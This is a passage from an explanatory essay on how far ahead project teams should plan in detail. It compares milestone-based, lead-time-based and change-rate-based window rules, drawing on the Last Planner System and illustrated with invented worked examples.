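### A rule with a minimum and a maximum

When milestones are too far apart or don't fit the work, NDIA uses a defined period instead, such as its six-month window. It doesn't state how far away a milestone has to be before this applies, or what to do when one is too close.

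A combined rule can cover both situations. The team sets a minimum look-ahead and a maximum window, and then plans each wave as follows:

- Aim for the next milestone whose result could change later tasks.
- Plan past that milestone if stopping there would leave less than the minimum look-ahead when the following wave takes effect.
- Stop at the maximum if the milestone is further away than that, and run the following wave early enough to preserve the minimum.

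The window starts on the day a wave takes effect. It lasts until the milestone, or for the minimum look-ahead plus the time until the next wave takes effect, whichever is longer, but no longer than the maximum.

Suppose the invented team sets a minimum look-ahead of three months and a maximum window of eight months. These numbers are illustrative, and a team would have to choose its own. Each wave after the first would start a month before it takes effect, giving the following schedule.

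| Wave takes effect | Detail ends | Window | Why it ends there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | Month 5 | 5 months | Preliminary design review |
| Month 2 | Month 9 | 7 months | Bridge past that review |
| Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 months | Critical design review |
| Month 9 | Month 16 | 7 months | Bridge past that review |
| Month 13 | Month 19 | 6 months | Test readiness review |
| Month 16 | Month 24 | 8 months | End of the project |

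The team has exactly three months of detail left just before each new wave takes effect. The last wave needs no bridge because the test readiness review affects when the tests happen more than what they are. The maximum limits none of the other windows, but it would if the design phase were longer. If the critical design review were due at month 17 from the start, it would be 11 months away at month 6, so the team would plan to month 14 instead. A wave taking effect at month 11 would reach the review.

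The combined rule gives up much of the simplicity of event waves. The team runs six waves instead of four, and the second starts only a month into the project. A calendar rule with the same minimum look-ahead would need seven-month windows and seven quarterly waves, only one more than the combined rule. The amount of detail written too early is also similar. At the preliminary design review, the calendar plan extends five months past the review and the combined plan four. At the critical design review, both extend four months past it. Under any rule, a team that keeps three months of detail in hand and takes a month to approve a wave must plan at least four months past a review before it can use the result. Event waves therefore have the clearest advantage for teams that can work with little detail in hand and approve new tasks quickly. For a team that needs a long look-ahead, a well-chosen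 calendar window may do almost as well.

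## Windows long enough for the longest lead time

If a calendar window or an event wave ends too soon, the team may find out what a later task needs when it is too late to order it. Under the lead-time rule, the team works out which item needed for future tasks will take longest to obtain and plans at least that far ahead.

Construction teams use a version of this rule in the Last Planner System, which Glenn Ballard and Greg Howell have developed since the early 1990s. A "last planner" is a front-line supervisor, such as a foreman, whose plan goes straight to a crew instead of feeding into someone else's plan.

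### How the Last Planner System prepares work

Ballard's (2000) doctoral thesis, *The last planner system of production control*, traces the method to a finding that construction crews completed only about half of the tasks in their weekly plans. The first remedy was to limit each weekly plan to tasks that were clearly defined, in the right order, the right size for the crew and free of obstacles. Completion then rose to about 65 to 70 percent. In most cases the remaining failures were mainly due to problems with materials, and a foreman who finds out on Monday that the pipe hasn't arrived can do little about it that week. Ballard therefore added a look-ahead period, in which the team finds and removes obstacles before a task reaches the weekly plan.

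The planning window is usually 3 to 12 weeks long. *2020 Current Process Benchmark for the Last Planner System of Project Planning and Control* (Ballard and Tommelein, 2021) gives a timing guide for a six-week window.

| Weeks before the task starts | What the team does |
|---|---|
| 6 | Starts looking for obstacles, beginning with missing information and materials, which are usually the hardest to resolve quickly |
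| 4 | Provisionally chooses the tasks that should be ready in time |
| 3 | Works out how the crew will carry out each task |
| 2 | Checks permits, labor and equipment |
| 1 | Supervisors promise specific tasks for the coming week |
| 0 | Crews do the work, and the team records which promises they kept |

The team keeps a table of possible obstacles with a row for each task. One row in Ballard's thesis covers the formwork for small interior walls. The contract, materials, space, equipment and labor are all in order, but a design question is still open and the reinforcing steel is not yet in place. Someone has to clear both before a foreman can promise the formwork.

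Ballard gives three rules for when a task may move forward, each stricter than the last. A task stays in the master schedule, which covers the whole project, unless the planner knows it cannot or should not happen on its planned date. It stays in the look-ahead period only if the planner is confident the team can make it ready. It can enter a weekly plan only once the team has removed every obstacle. If the planner loses confidence, the task moves to a later date.

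### What determines the length of the look-ahead period

In his thesis, Ballard bases the number of weeks in the window on the project's characteristics, the reliability of its planning, and the lead times for information, materials, labor and equipment. In a list of frequently asked questions, Ballard and Tommelein give a simpler rule, that the team should look ahead by the number of weeks it needs to remove the obstacle with the longest lead time.

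In their explanation, the lead time that counts is the time needed to solve a problem with drawings or materials that the team has already scheduled. In their example, a task enters the look-ahead period while its drawings are running late, and a six-week period gives the team six weeks to speed them up. Anything that takes longer than the look-ahead period to produce and deliver belongs in a higher-level schedule, so a detector with a seven-month lead time doesn't call for a seven-month look-ahead.

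Their glossary likewise defines a long-lead item as one whose lead time exceeds the project's look-ahead period. A part that takes ten weeks to arrive is a long-lead item on a project that looks six weeks ahead, but not on one that looks twelve weeks ahead. Under this definition, a project treats purchases that take longer than its look-ahead period separately, rather than lengthening the period to cover them.

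Elsewhere in the document, they come closer to the stricter rule. For parts made just in time, they advise that fabrication and delivery should take less time than the look-ahead period. For parts stocked on site, the period only has to cover moving them to where the crew will install them. A team can therefore shorten a lead time by paying for stock. If the hypothetical team kept a spare detector in a warehouse two weeks away, the detector's lead time would fall from seven months to two weeks.

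Ballard's thesis also gives a reason to doubt that a longer window would solve slow deliveries. A team can time its orders to match actual progress only if it can predict that progress further ahead than the supplier's lead time. This works for concrete, which a supplier can deliver at short notice. For most other supplies, Ballard writes, lead times are much longer than the period over which contractors can predict their work accurately. A longer window would reveal the need for a part in time to order it, but the team might still order it for the wrong date.

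### The lead-time condition

A team that does want its detailed plan to reveal every need in time can calculate how long the window has to be.

A need just beyond the end of one wave first appears in the next. By then the team has only the minimum look-ahead left, which is the window W less the planning interval R and the approval time A. That must be at least as long as the longest lead time, L:

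W − R − A ≥ L

or

**W ≥ L + R + A**

The window needs to be longer than the lead time unless the team replans continuously and approves changes at once. For example, a Last Planner team that renews its plan once a week has to look seven weeks ahead to give every task a full six weeks of lead time.

The hypothetical team has to order its detector by month 6. Suppose approval is immediate, and nobody thinks about the detector until integration enters the detailed plan.

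With a six-month window renewed every three months, the wave at month 6 covers work only up to month 12. The wave at month 9 is the first to include integration, so the team orders the detector then, and it arrives at month 16.

Event waves do worse here. The team plans up to the critical design review at month 12 and opens the next wave then, so the detector arrives at month 19, when the team should have been ready for the test readiness review.

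The condition gives a window of 7 + 3 + 0 = 10 months. The wave at month 3 then reaches month 13, when integration starts. A planner who includes that date sees the need at month 3, with three months to spare, while one who stops just short of it doesn't see the need until month 6, the last chance to order on time.

| Rule | Team first sees the need | Detector arrives | Delay to integration |
|---|---|---|---|
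| Six-month window, renewed every three months | Month 9 | Month 16 | 3 months |
| Event waves | Month 12 | Month 19 | 6 months |
| Ten-month window, renewed every three months | Month 3 | By month 13 | None |

The combined rule from the previous section doesn't solve the problem either if the minimum look-ahead is three months. The detailed plan doesn't cover month 13 until the wave that takes effect at month 9, so the detector is again three months late. The team would have to raise the minimum to seven months.

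With monthly waves and immediate approval, an eight-month window would be enough for the detector. If the waves stay quarterly and approval takes a month, the team needs an eleven-month window. It can shorten the approval delay if a manager has authority to place an order as soon as a planner drafts the task.

L has to cover the whole process of obtaining the item, which may begin well before the supplier accepts an order. If the supplier needs seven months and the team first spends two months writing the specification and comparing bids, L is nine months and the quarterly window becomes twelve months. The supplier may also deliver late, so a careful planner would add a margin. No window can help if the project needs the item less than L after its first day.

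### Tracking long-lead items separately

The ten-month window would cause a lot of rework for the sake of one order. By month 9, three months before the critical design review, the invented team would have written tasks for everything up to month 19, including all of integration. In the earlier illustration, writing the integration tasks that early meant rewriting a fifth of them on average.

It is cheaper to give the order its own line in the schedule. Ballard and Tommelein advise keeping the master schedule at the level of milestones when the project starts, with exceptions for long-lead items and for tasks that must begin early to supply later phases. For each such item, the planner works backward from the date of the need:

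latest order date = date of need − lead time

For the detector, this is month 6 (13 − 7). The order appears in the schedule from the first day, while integration remains a single planning package. If the two are linked, the order date moves whenever the integration forecast moves.

The window then only has to be long enough for the things the team doesn't track separately. If the longest lead time among those is two months, with quarterly waves and a month for approval, the condition gives 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 months, so the original six-month window is enough.

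Even with a ten-month window, a team would still need the order date. Ballard and Tommelein warn against removing an obstacle too early, because materials that arrive long before a crew needs them can get in the way and cause rework. If the hypothetical team ordered the detector when it saw the need at month 3, it would be buying the part before the design's preliminary review, and the detector would sit in storage from month 10 to month 13.

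A separate list only works if someone knows what to put on it. Suppose integration also needs an unusual vacuum seal with a five-month lead time, and nobody realizes this until they write the assembly tasks. With a six-month window and quarterly waves, the team finds out at month 9 and gets the seal at month 14, a month late. Writing detailed tasks is one of the main ways to discover needs like this, so a team that relies on a list instead of a longer window loses some protection against discovering them too late.

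A team can recover part of it by searching for needs further ahead than it writes tasks. In 2000, Ballard had planners break activities into individual assignments before the activities entered the look-ahead period. Under the 2021 guidance, work can enter in larger pieces, and the team first looks for missing materials and information that affect a whole piece. It doesn't have to divide the work into separate operations until three weeks before the start. The invented team could do the same ten months ahead, asking the engineers what integration will require without yet deciding who will fit which part on which day. It could keep the answers in the moderately detailed middle band that Oltmann describes. The team would identify the need for the vacuum seal if an engineer could foresee it from a rough description of the work, but probably not if the need depended on a detail of the assembly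 sequence.

Neither a longer window nor a list helps if the team doesn't yet know what to order. The team must order the detector by month 6, but the design isn't settled until the critical design review at month 12. If the reviewers might choose a different detector, waiting for their decision delays integration by six months, and ordering early risks buying the wrong part. Ballard and Tommelein call the point at which an alternative stops being available the "last responsible moment", and they want the master schedule to include such alternatives as well as purchases. The team in the example could choose the detector at the preliminary design review in month 5, or design a housing that fits either of two models. Either way, it has to start thinking about the detector well before month 6.

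### Measuring how well teams look ahead

The Last Planner System has three measures of whether a team's preparation is working. Percent plan complete is the share of a week's promised tasks that crews finish. Tasks made ready is the share of tasks in an earlier look-ahead plan that later appear in the weekly plan. Tasks anticipated is the share of tasks in the weekly plan that were already in the earlier look-ahead plan.

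Ballard and Tommelein illustrate the last two with lettered tasks. Suppose the look-ahead plan for next week lists tasks A, B, C, D and E, but the weekly plan contains A, B, E and F. Three of the five tasks on the look-ahead plan reached the weekly plan, so tasks made ready is 60 percent. Planners had foreseen three of the four tasks in the weekly plan, so tasks anticipated is 75 percent. The first figure falls when the team fails to remove obstacles, and the second falls when unexpected work like F appears.

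Early figures in Ballard's thesis suggest that planners' ability to predict tasks declines quickly. Plans made two weeks ahead contained only about half of the tasks that later appeared in the weekly plan, and plans made three weeks ahead contained 40 percent. Ballard attributes much of this to teams not working out in detail how they would do the work, which better preparation could correct. The figures are also less worrying for purchases than for tasks, because a plan can list the wrong tasks for a given week and still correctly show that the crew will need pipe.

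Definitions of these measures have changed, so figures from different studies may not be comparable. In a 2008 paper's example, nine tasks appear on a look-ahead plan, ten on the weekly plan and five on both. The paper divides five by nine and calls the result, about 56 percent, "tasks anticipated". Under the 2021 definitions, that ratio is "tasks made ready", and "tasks anticipated" is five divided by ten, or 50 percent.

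### Simulations of look-ahead planning

No one can run the same project twice with different preparation, so Hamzeh, Saab and colleagues, including Ballard and Tommelein, tested the idea on a computer model in *Understanding the role of "tasks anticipated" in lookahead planning through simulation* (2015).

The simulated project has 2,080 pieces of work, and 40 enter a six-week look-ahead period each week. As a piece gets closer to its start date, the model splits it at random into two, three or four tasks, which makes about 120 new tasks a week. At the standard settings, half of these are ready in the week before the work is due. Of the other half, 30 percent go into the weekly plan because the team still has a chance of clearing their obstacles, and the rest wait. The model also adds unforeseen tasks at the last minute.

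During the week, crews complete 85 percent of the tasks that seemed ready, 60 percent of those that still had obstacles and 50 percent of the last-minute tasks. Unfinished tasks go back into the planning process. With 40 last-minute tasks, one week's new work would produce a plan of 118 tasks, and crews would finish about 82 of them, or 69 percent.

Hamzeh and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, they varied the number of last-minute tasks, and in the second, the share of tasks that were ready in the week before execution. Each experiment had eleven settings, and they ran the model 100 times at each one.

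| What changed | Tasks anticipated | Average project duration |
|---|---|---|
| Last-minute tasks, from none to the highest level | Fell from 100% to 50% | Rose from 59 to 61 weeks |
| Tasks ready in the week before execution, from none to all | Rose from 74.1% to 74.7% | Fell from 82.7 to 55 weeks |

Hamzeh and colleagues conclude that anticipating more tasks can shorten a project, but their results suggest that removing obstacles matters much more. In the second experiment, the project became almost 28 weeks shorter while the share of tasks anticipated rose by less than one percentage point, so better anticipation can hardly explain the gain. In the first experiment, halving the share of tasks anticipated added only two weeks. Hamzeh and colleagues explain that the size of this increase depends on the share of last-minute tasks that crews complete, which is half in the model.

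That assumption probably understates the harm of surprises in projects with long lead times. A crew may well finish half of its unexpected tasks in the week they appear if the tasks need only people and common tools. But if an unexpected task needs a detector, the crew can't finish it for seven months.

The direction of the second result follows largely from the model's rules, under which crews complete tasks that seem ready more often than tasks with known obstacles. The size of the effect depends on settings that Hamzeh and colleagues describe as hypothetical. A project in the model also can't finish in under 52 weeks, because its 2,080 pieces of work enter the look-ahead period at 40 a week. The best result, 55 weeks, is close to that minimum.

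The 2015 results cover duration but not the share of weekly promises kept, though the settings allow a rough estimate of how preparation would affect that share. The calculation that gave 69 percent gives about 55 percent if no tasks are ready in advance and 76 percent if all of them are, leaving out work carried over from earlier weeks. Hamzeh's doctoral thesis, *Improving Construction Workflow* (2009), used a simulation of the same process and found that improving either tasks anticipated or tasks made ready increased the percentage of the weekly plan that crews completed.

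The 2015 experiments varied only the quality of preparation and kept the look-ahead period at six weeks, so the results can't show whether four or twelve weeks would have been better. Obstacles in the model also have no individual lead times, so a task's chance of becoming ready doesn't depend on whether it is waiting for a permit or for a part from overseas. Hamzeh and colleagues list the lead times for removing different kinds of obstacles as a subject for future research. To test the lead-time rule, a model would have to include those lead times and vary the window while keeping the quality of preparation the same.

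### Evidence from real projects

Field research shows that teams can miss long-lead needs even when they have a look-ahead plan. In *Improving Construction Work Flow*, a 2008 conference paper, Hamzeh, Ballard and Tommelein studied two US health care projects that used the Last Planner System, one a hospital renovation under construction and the other a new hospital still in preconstruction. They also drew on early results from a survey of people who used the method in the United States and elsewhere.

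Teams found and removed some obstacles while preparing their weekly plans, but they missed others with lead times longer than a week. The projects mostly made their look-ahead plans by copying the next few weeks of the master schedule. The copied activities were too general to show what each task needed, and some projects had not consulted suppliers, subcontractors or the supervisors who would direct the work. At least some of the missed obstacles probably fell within the look-ahead period, in which case copying more weeks of the schedule would not have revealed them.

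The 2008 paper recommends that teams check for missing materials and information as soon as work enters a six-week window. By four weeks before the start, they should postpone any work they are not confident of having ready. Where possible, they should clear the remaining obstacles two weeks before the start. The same three researchers later developed a standard procedure in *Rethinking Lookahead Planning to Optimize Construction Workflow* and advise projects to adapt it to their own size and culture.

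Some teams that used the whole method have reported good results. Ballard's thesis cites a 1998 account of a design project that included look-ahead planning. The team kept about 75 percent of its weekly promises, finished the design about 10 percent earlier than expected and cut design costs by 7 percent. But the project adopted several practices together, so we can't tell from these figures how much the look-ahead period or its length contributed. The method's developers also wrote or co-wrote most of this research.

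Better evidence would require projects to record how accurate their look-ahead plans are, and few do. Ballard and Tommelein list measuring look-ahead performance among the three parts of the Last Planner System that teams use least, and they say that many teams who claim to use the system plan only the coming week. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had tracked tasks anticipated or tasks made ready more than one week ahead, although Ballard's thesis had given an early figure for a longer gap. None of the twenty topics they proposed for future research was a comparison of look-ahead periods of different lengths.

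## Windows scaled to how fast plans change

Long lead times are a reason to plan further ahead in detail, but the usual reason to stop is that the details will change. Under a change-rate rule, the team estimates how quickly its detailed tasks go out of date and ends the window where it expects to rewrite too many of them.

### What the guidance recommends

NDIA comes close to stating this rule. It advises programs to maintain enough accurate detail to manage the work, but not to plan so far ahead that they must repeatedly change the plan to keep it relevant. GAO similarly warns against detailing ill-defined later work so early that the details need constant revision. Neither gives a figure for how much revision is too much.

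Two factors on NDIA's list, the quality of the requirements and experience with similar programs, clearly affect how fast a plan changes. If the requirements are vague, the customer will clarify them later and the tasks will have to change. A team that has built similar instruments will need to correct fewer of its tasks. The list also includes the phasing of the program's events and the program's level of risk. The effect of risk is less clear, because it can justify planning in either less detail or more.

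Githens explains the idea with a boat crossing an unknown sea. If the crew can see 5 miles and the crossing is 25 to 30 miles, they should stop to rechart their course at least five times. He also cites research by Gina Colarelli O'Connor and Mark Rice, who found four types of uncertainty in product development: technical, market, organizational and resource. A team that looks only at technical uncertainty may overestimate how long its plan will last. The team in the invented example might know exactly how to assemble its instrument and still have to rewrite the assembly tasks because its best technician has moved to another project.

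As a program matures, its plans should change less, so under this rule its windows should get longer. NDIA does observe that windows tend to lengthen after the early design phases, but this is weak evidence for the rule. NDIA's windows usually end at a milestone, so they may be shorter early on only because the early reviews are closer together.

### Three kinds of work

Hamzeh's thesis sorts construction work into three classes by how uncertain it is, and recommends preparing for each one differently.

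| Class | Examples | How to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Making precast concrete or standard wall panels | Identify tasks and remove obstacles long before the work starts |
| Moderately uncertain | Closing ceilings and walls, pouring concrete slabs on site | Coordinate closely and remove most obstacles in the week of the work |
| Highly emergent | Creative, marine and offshore work | Respond quickly to new tasks, and leave a task out of the weekly plan until the team is sure it can clear the obstacles |

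Closing a ceiling is only moderately uncertain because the task is familiar, but several trades have to finish their work above the ceiling first. Emergent tasks arise from earlier work in ways that nobody can fully predict.

One of the thesis's simulations shows why early preparation doesn't suit every class. Hamzeh varied the share of tasks that planners judged ready a week ahead and the share of those that really were ready. With the experiment's settings, his formula gives a completion rate of about 59 percent if planners judge no tasks ready in advance. If they judge every task ready and 85 percent really are, the rate rises to about 81 percent. If only half are, it falls to 50 percent. In that case, the team in the model does better by working on obstacles during the week itself.

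The settings are hypothetical, and the classes describe the last few weeks before work starts. Hamzeh doesn't measure how often tasks in each class change over several months, so applying the classes to a six-month window is an extrapolation. It is plausible because work that nobody can predict three weeks ahead is unlikely to be predictable three months ahead.

### A simple model of how plans age

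Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a fixed share of planned detail, c, goes out of date each month. The share still valid after t months is then:

share still valid = (1 − c)^t

If c is 10 percent, 90 percent of the detail is still valid after one month, 90 percent of that after two, and so on. The table compares this with a slower rate, which might suit stable work, and a faster rate, which might suit emergent work. All three rates are invented.

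| | 3% a month | 10% a month | 25% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid after 3 months | 91% | 73% | 42% |
| Valid after 6 months | 83% | 53% | 18% |
| Valid after 12 months | 69% | 28% | 3% |
| Window if the team accepts 30% rework | 11.7 months | 3.4 months | 1.2 months |

To find the window, the team chooses the largest share of rework it will accept, r, and solves for the time at which that much detail has gone out of date:

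W = ln(1 − r) ÷ ln(1 − c)

With r at 30 percent and c at 10 percent, this is ln(0.7) ÷ ln(0.9), or about 3.4 months.

The 30 percent applies to tasks at the far end of the window. Tasks nearer the start have less time to change, so the average across the window is lower. The far end matters most, though, because every wave after the first adds its new tasks there. With a six-month window and quarterly waves, each later wave adds tasks for work three to six months away. At 10 percent a month, the team would rewrite about 37 percent of those tasks before the work starts.

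A team with a short window also has to plan more often. If the invented team kept its quarterly waves and one-month approvals, a 3.4-month window would give a minimum look-ahead of 3.4 − 3 − 1 = −0.6 months, so the detailed plan would run out before each new wave took effect. With monthly waves, the minimum look-ahead would be 1.4 months. A team whose plans change quickly therefore needs frequent waves and fast approval as well as a short window.

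The choice of 30 percent is a judgment about costs. Suppose it takes ten hours to rewrite a task and get the new version approved. Suppose also that having the task in the schedule early saves three hours on average, because other managers can plan around it. The team breaks even when the chance of a rewrite is 3 ÷ 10, or 30 percent:

acceptable chance of rework = benefit of early detail ÷ cost of replacing it

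If simpler approval cut the time required to six hours, the team could accept 50 percent, and its window would grow to 6.6 months. A team with a slow change process should plan less far ahead than one with a quick process, even if their plans go out of date at the same rate.

### What the model leaves out

The model counts every change equally, but some changes take much more work than others. Moving a task by a week takes a scheduler a few minutes. Changing the order in which the team assembles the instrument could mean rewriting thirty linked tasks and cancelling a crane. If the only details that change often are easy to revise, a long window may add very little work.

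Changes can also arrive together. Suppose two projects each lose, on average, 47 percent of their detail over six months. The first loses a little every month, while the second has a 47 percent chance that a single decision by its reviewers will make the whole plan obsolete. The model describes only the first project well. Shortening the second project's window from six months to four doesn't help unless the shorter window ends before the decision, which is a reason to end waves at milestones.

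The rate is also likely to change during a project. Hamzeh reproduces the "cone of uncertainty", a diagram by the software writer Steve McConnell in which uncertainty narrows as a project proceeds. Suppose 10 percent of the invented team's detail goes out of date each month until the critical design review at month 12, and 3 percent each month afterwards. A task written at month 9 for work at month 15 then has a 67 percent chance of lasting, compared with 53 percent at a constant 10 percent. The team should use the rate it expects over the coming months, which may differ from the one in its records.

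The model's biggest omission is the value of having the detail. It estimates how much work the team will redo, but it reflects the benefit only in the choice of 30 percent, which treats all tasks alike. Detailing one task early might save no time, while detailing another might reveal that the team must order a part this month.

### Estimating the rate from a project's records

A team that has run several waves can estimate its own rate. It needs a saved copy of the schedule from each wave and the change requests since then. For each detailed task, the team records how far ahead it was first written and whether anyone rewrote it before it started. It then groups the tasks by distance and finds the monthly rate for each group:

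monthly rate = 1 − (share unchanged)^(1 ÷ months ahead)

The following records are invented.

| Written about | Tasks | Rewritten before starting | Monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months ahead | 60 | 11 (18%) | 9.6% |
| 4 months ahead | 50 | 17 (34%) | 9.9% |
| 6 months ahead | 40 | 19 (48%) | 10.2% |

The three rates are nearly equal, so a constant 10 percent describes this project fairly well. If the rate were 20 percent in the first row and 5 percent in the last, the team should instead use the table to find the distance at which it rewrites about 30 percent of tasks, and set the window there.

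Hamzeh works through a two-week example of this kind of comparison. A look-ahead plan contains 20 tasks. The team's weekly plan includes 14 of them and 4 new ones. By the end of the week, the crews have finished 11 of the original 20. Hamzeh calculates tasks anticipated as 14 of 18 (78 percent) and tasks made ready, counting only finished tasks, as 11 of 20 (55 percent).

The input to the survival model should be the share of the original tasks that stayed in the plan, which is 14 of 20, or 70 percent. This share matches the 2021 definition of tasks made ready, but neither earlier figure measures it exactly. It doesn't count the four new tasks. A team should record those separately, because missing tasks can hurt a project even if the team never has to rewrite the existing ones.

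Before counting rewrites, the team has to define them. A sensible definition would include changes to what a task produces, who does it, how long it takes or what it depends on. It would exclude a task that starts later only because the one before it ran late, since the scheduling software moves those dates automatically. Deleted tasks should count too. An analyst who looks only at tasks that eventually started will miss them and overestimate how stable the plan was.

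Records can also understate how often plans change because some outdated tasks are never corrected. If a change request takes ten hours, a busy manager may leave an outdated task in the schedule and quietly do something else. A freeze period has a similar effect because it blocks most changes to near-term tasks, even when the tasks are out of date. The re-evaluation that NDIA recommends at each wave gives the team a chance to identify tasks it would now write differently.

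Small samples leave a wide margin of error. In the invented records, the team rewrote 19 of the 40 tasks it had planned six months ahead. If the tasks changed independently, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 63 percent, which corresponds to windows from about 5.5 months down to 2.2. The range is even wider if tasks change together, because 40 tasks that all depend on one design decision provide closer to one observation's worth of evidence than 40.

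A new project has no records, so its first estimate has to come from similar projects, which may be why NDIA's list includes experience. The estimate should improve with each wave, and the team can use the latest count of rewritten tasks when it periodically reviews the window.

### Why one common index doesn't measure the rate

Many programs already track how well they forecast. The Current Execution Index, which NDIA describes in its guide, compares a forecast with what happened over one reporting period, typically a month. At the start of the period, the scheduler saves a copy of the schedule showing which tasks should finish during it. At the end, the scheduler counts how many of those tasks did finish:

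index = forecast tasks that finished ÷ tasks forecast to finish

In NDIA's example, the schedule shows 37 tasks finishing in the period and 29 of them do, so the index is 29 ÷ 37 = 0.78. The index counts only tasks that were forecast to finish in the period, so it can't exceed 1. NDIA advises keeping it above 0.80 and associates lower scores with an inability to forecast work and follow through, but its description of the index gives no data to support that threshold.

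The index covers only the nearest period because the scheduler takes a new copy each time. A team could rewrite half its tasks in the six months before they start and still score 0.95, as long as it had settled them all by the last monthly copy. The detail it wrote six months ahead would still have been nearly worthless.

The index also measures whether tasks finish on time, not whether their descriptions change. A task may miss its date because a supplier was late, even though its description is still accurate. Treating 0.78 as the model's monthly survival rate would therefore be a mistake. It would imply that 22 percent of the plan goes out of date every month and that the window should be only 1.4 months long, when most of the eight late tasks may just finish the following month.

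The reasons for the misses are more useful than the score. NDIA tells teams to ask whether the work was ill-defined, whether managers changed its priority or moved people elsewhere, and whether a customer or vendor caused the delay. If most of the eight tasks were ill-defined, the team may be writing detail before it understands the work. If vendors caused most of the misses, a shorter window won't help.

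A team could extend the index by keeping its old forecasts. Comparing this month's finishes with the forecasts made one, three and six months ago would show how quickly the score falls as forecasts reach further ahead. The score still wouldn't distinguish late tasks from rewritten ones, but it would cover the whole window and need no new data.

### Different windows for different parts of a project

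A single rate can hide large differences within a project. Suppose half of the invented project's tasks, such as preparing the test laboratory, age at 3 percent a month, and the other half, such as writing experimental control software, age at 25 percent. The average over the first month is 14 percent, which gives a window of 2.4 months. That is twice as long as the software team can use and about a fifth as long as would suit the laboratory tasks.

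The average also understates how much of the plan's distant detail stays valid. If 14 percent of the detail went out of date each month, only 16 percent would still be valid after a year. The actual figure is 36 percent, nearly all of it for the laboratory, because the software tasks go out of date early.

Differences like these support NDIA's suggestion of separate windows for parts with different "baseline volatility". The laboratory manager could plan in detail about a year ahead, and the software team about a month ahead. Planning needs more care where the two parts meet. If the laboratory needs a working version of the software by month 16, that date belongs in both plans from the start, even though the software team won't write the tasks needed to meet it until a few weeks before.

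Separate windows also add waves and dates to coordinate. For a project with only two or three hundred tasks, two windows are probably enough, one for work that rarely changes and one for everything else.

### When the detail lasts 3.4 months and the order needs ten

The change-rate rule can contradict the lead-time rule. If plans change at 10 percent a month, the invented team's window should be 3.4 months, but with detailed planning alone, the team would need a 10-month window to find out in time that it needs the detector. Details written 10 months ahead would have only a 35 percent chance of staying unchanged until the work starts.

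A compromise between the two rules would be worse than following either one. With a 6.7-month window and quarterly waves, integration would first enter the detailed plan at month 9, so the detector would arrive three months late. The team would also rewrite about half of the tasks at the far end of the window.

The team has better choices because the two numbers mostly concern different facts. The order depends on which detector the instrument needs, while the integration tasks depend on who will fit which part, in what sequence and with what tools. The choice of detector may be fairly settled while the assembly sequence is still changing every month.

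Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the critical design review at month 12 will require a different detector. A detector costs $100,000, and each month of delay costs $50,000. These figures and the costs of the four choices below are invented.

The team could **authorize only the order**, buying the detector at month 6 and leaving integration as a planning package. NDIA's guide allows this because it accepts work packages beyond the end of the window. If the reviewers choose a different detector, the team wastes $100,000 and waits until month 19 for the replacement, six months late. The expected cost is 0.2 × ($100,000 + $300,000) = $80,000.

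**The team buys an option.** It pays the supplier $60,000 to build the parts common to both detectors and then, within a month of the review, to finish whichever one the reviewers choose. The detector arrives at month 13 in either case, so there is no delay.

**Redesign.** The engineers spend $45,000 on a housing and electronics that work with either detector, so the reviewers have much less reason to reject the one on order. If the chance of a wrong order falls to 5 percent, the expected cost is $45,000 + 0.05 × $400,000 = $65,000.

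**Accept the delay.** The team waits for the review, orders at month 12 and starts integration six months late. This costs $300,000.

The option is cheapest here, but only slightly, and small differences in the figures would change which choice is cheapest. The most important figure is the chance of choosing the wrong detector. If it is below 15 percent, ordering alone costs less than the option, because 0.15 × $400,000 is $60,000. Waiting costs less than ordering alone only if a month of delay costs less than about $4,200, which might be true of a research project with no deadline and a team that has other work.

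The sponsor's ability to absorb a loss matters as well as expected cost. Ordering alone carries a one in five chance of a $400,000 loss, and a sponsor who can't absorb that may prefer to pay a certain $60,000. Options and redesigns also aren't always available. A supplier may refuse to reserve capacity, or the two detectors may be too different to share a housing. Githens lists preserving options and minimizing regrets among the investment objectives of development projects, while deployment projects aim for efficiency. This suggests that teams doing inventive work should ask suppliers about options early, while there is still time to negotiate.

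### Why risky work may deserve more detail

GAO and NDIA both advise splitting critical or risky planning packages early, although uncertainty alone would be a reason to plan the riskiest work last and in the least detail. GAO recommends the early split to understand the workflow better, and NDIA recommends it to help with schedule analysis and reduce risk.

Detail can be useful even if the team later throws it away. Suppose the invented team writes 10 integration tasks 10 months ahead, at five hours each, and expects to rewrite 65 percent of them. The rewriting adds about 33 hours, or $3,300 at $100 an hour. But working through the assembly also has a 10 percent chance of revealing a missing part that would otherwise delay the project by a month. If a month's delay costs $50,000, that chance is worth $5,000 on average, which is more than the rewriting costs.

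If integration could slip by three months without affecting the finish date, the same discovery would prevent no delay and the extra planning would not be worth $3,300. Being on the critical path matters because it makes problems found late more expensive, though it doesn't make the detail any more accurate.

The team can reduce the effort further by keeping this early detail out of the baseline. Neither guide asks for complete work packages here. GAO recommends "smaller activities" and NDIA "smaller elements", so the team could divide the six-month integration block into four or five smaller blocks and keep its notes on the assembly sequence separately. The team would then have far fewer tasks to put through the formal change process when the design changes.

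Careful preparation can also make uncertain work more predictable. Hamzeh counts lifting a chimney stack on an industrial site as stable work, alongside making precast panels. The lift is a unique operation and a failure would be very serious, but it counts as stable because the team checks the crane, the crew and everything else it requires long before the day. The rate at which a plan changes therefore depends partly on how much effort the team puts into preparation, but the survival model treats the rate as fixed.

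Preparation helps with the chimney because most of what could go wrong can be known in advance. An engineer can calculate the load and inspect the ground under the crane. An offshore crew can't find out next month's weather by planning in more detail, so they would do better to keep the task list short, leave slack in the schedule and have other work ready for days when they can't go out.

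## Experiments on planning length in production scheduling

Factories also plan a limited distance ahead and extend the plan as they go, which production researchers call a rolling schedule. A factory with an eight-week window carries out the first week of its plan, adds a new eighth week and recalculates the rest. Researchers have compared planning lengths directly by running the same customer demand through a computer model under many different windows.

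Much of this research concerns how much of a product to order at once. Each order has a fixed cost, such as the cost of resetting a machine, which favors a few large orders. But large orders leave stock that costs money to hold. The right size for today's order therefore depends on demand in later periods, and the planner has to decide how many of those periods to consider.

### The forecast horizon

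The forecast horizon is the point beyond which new data cannot change the first decision. If it lies five weeks ahead, a planner who knows the demand and costs for those five weeks can place today's order without knowing anything about week six.

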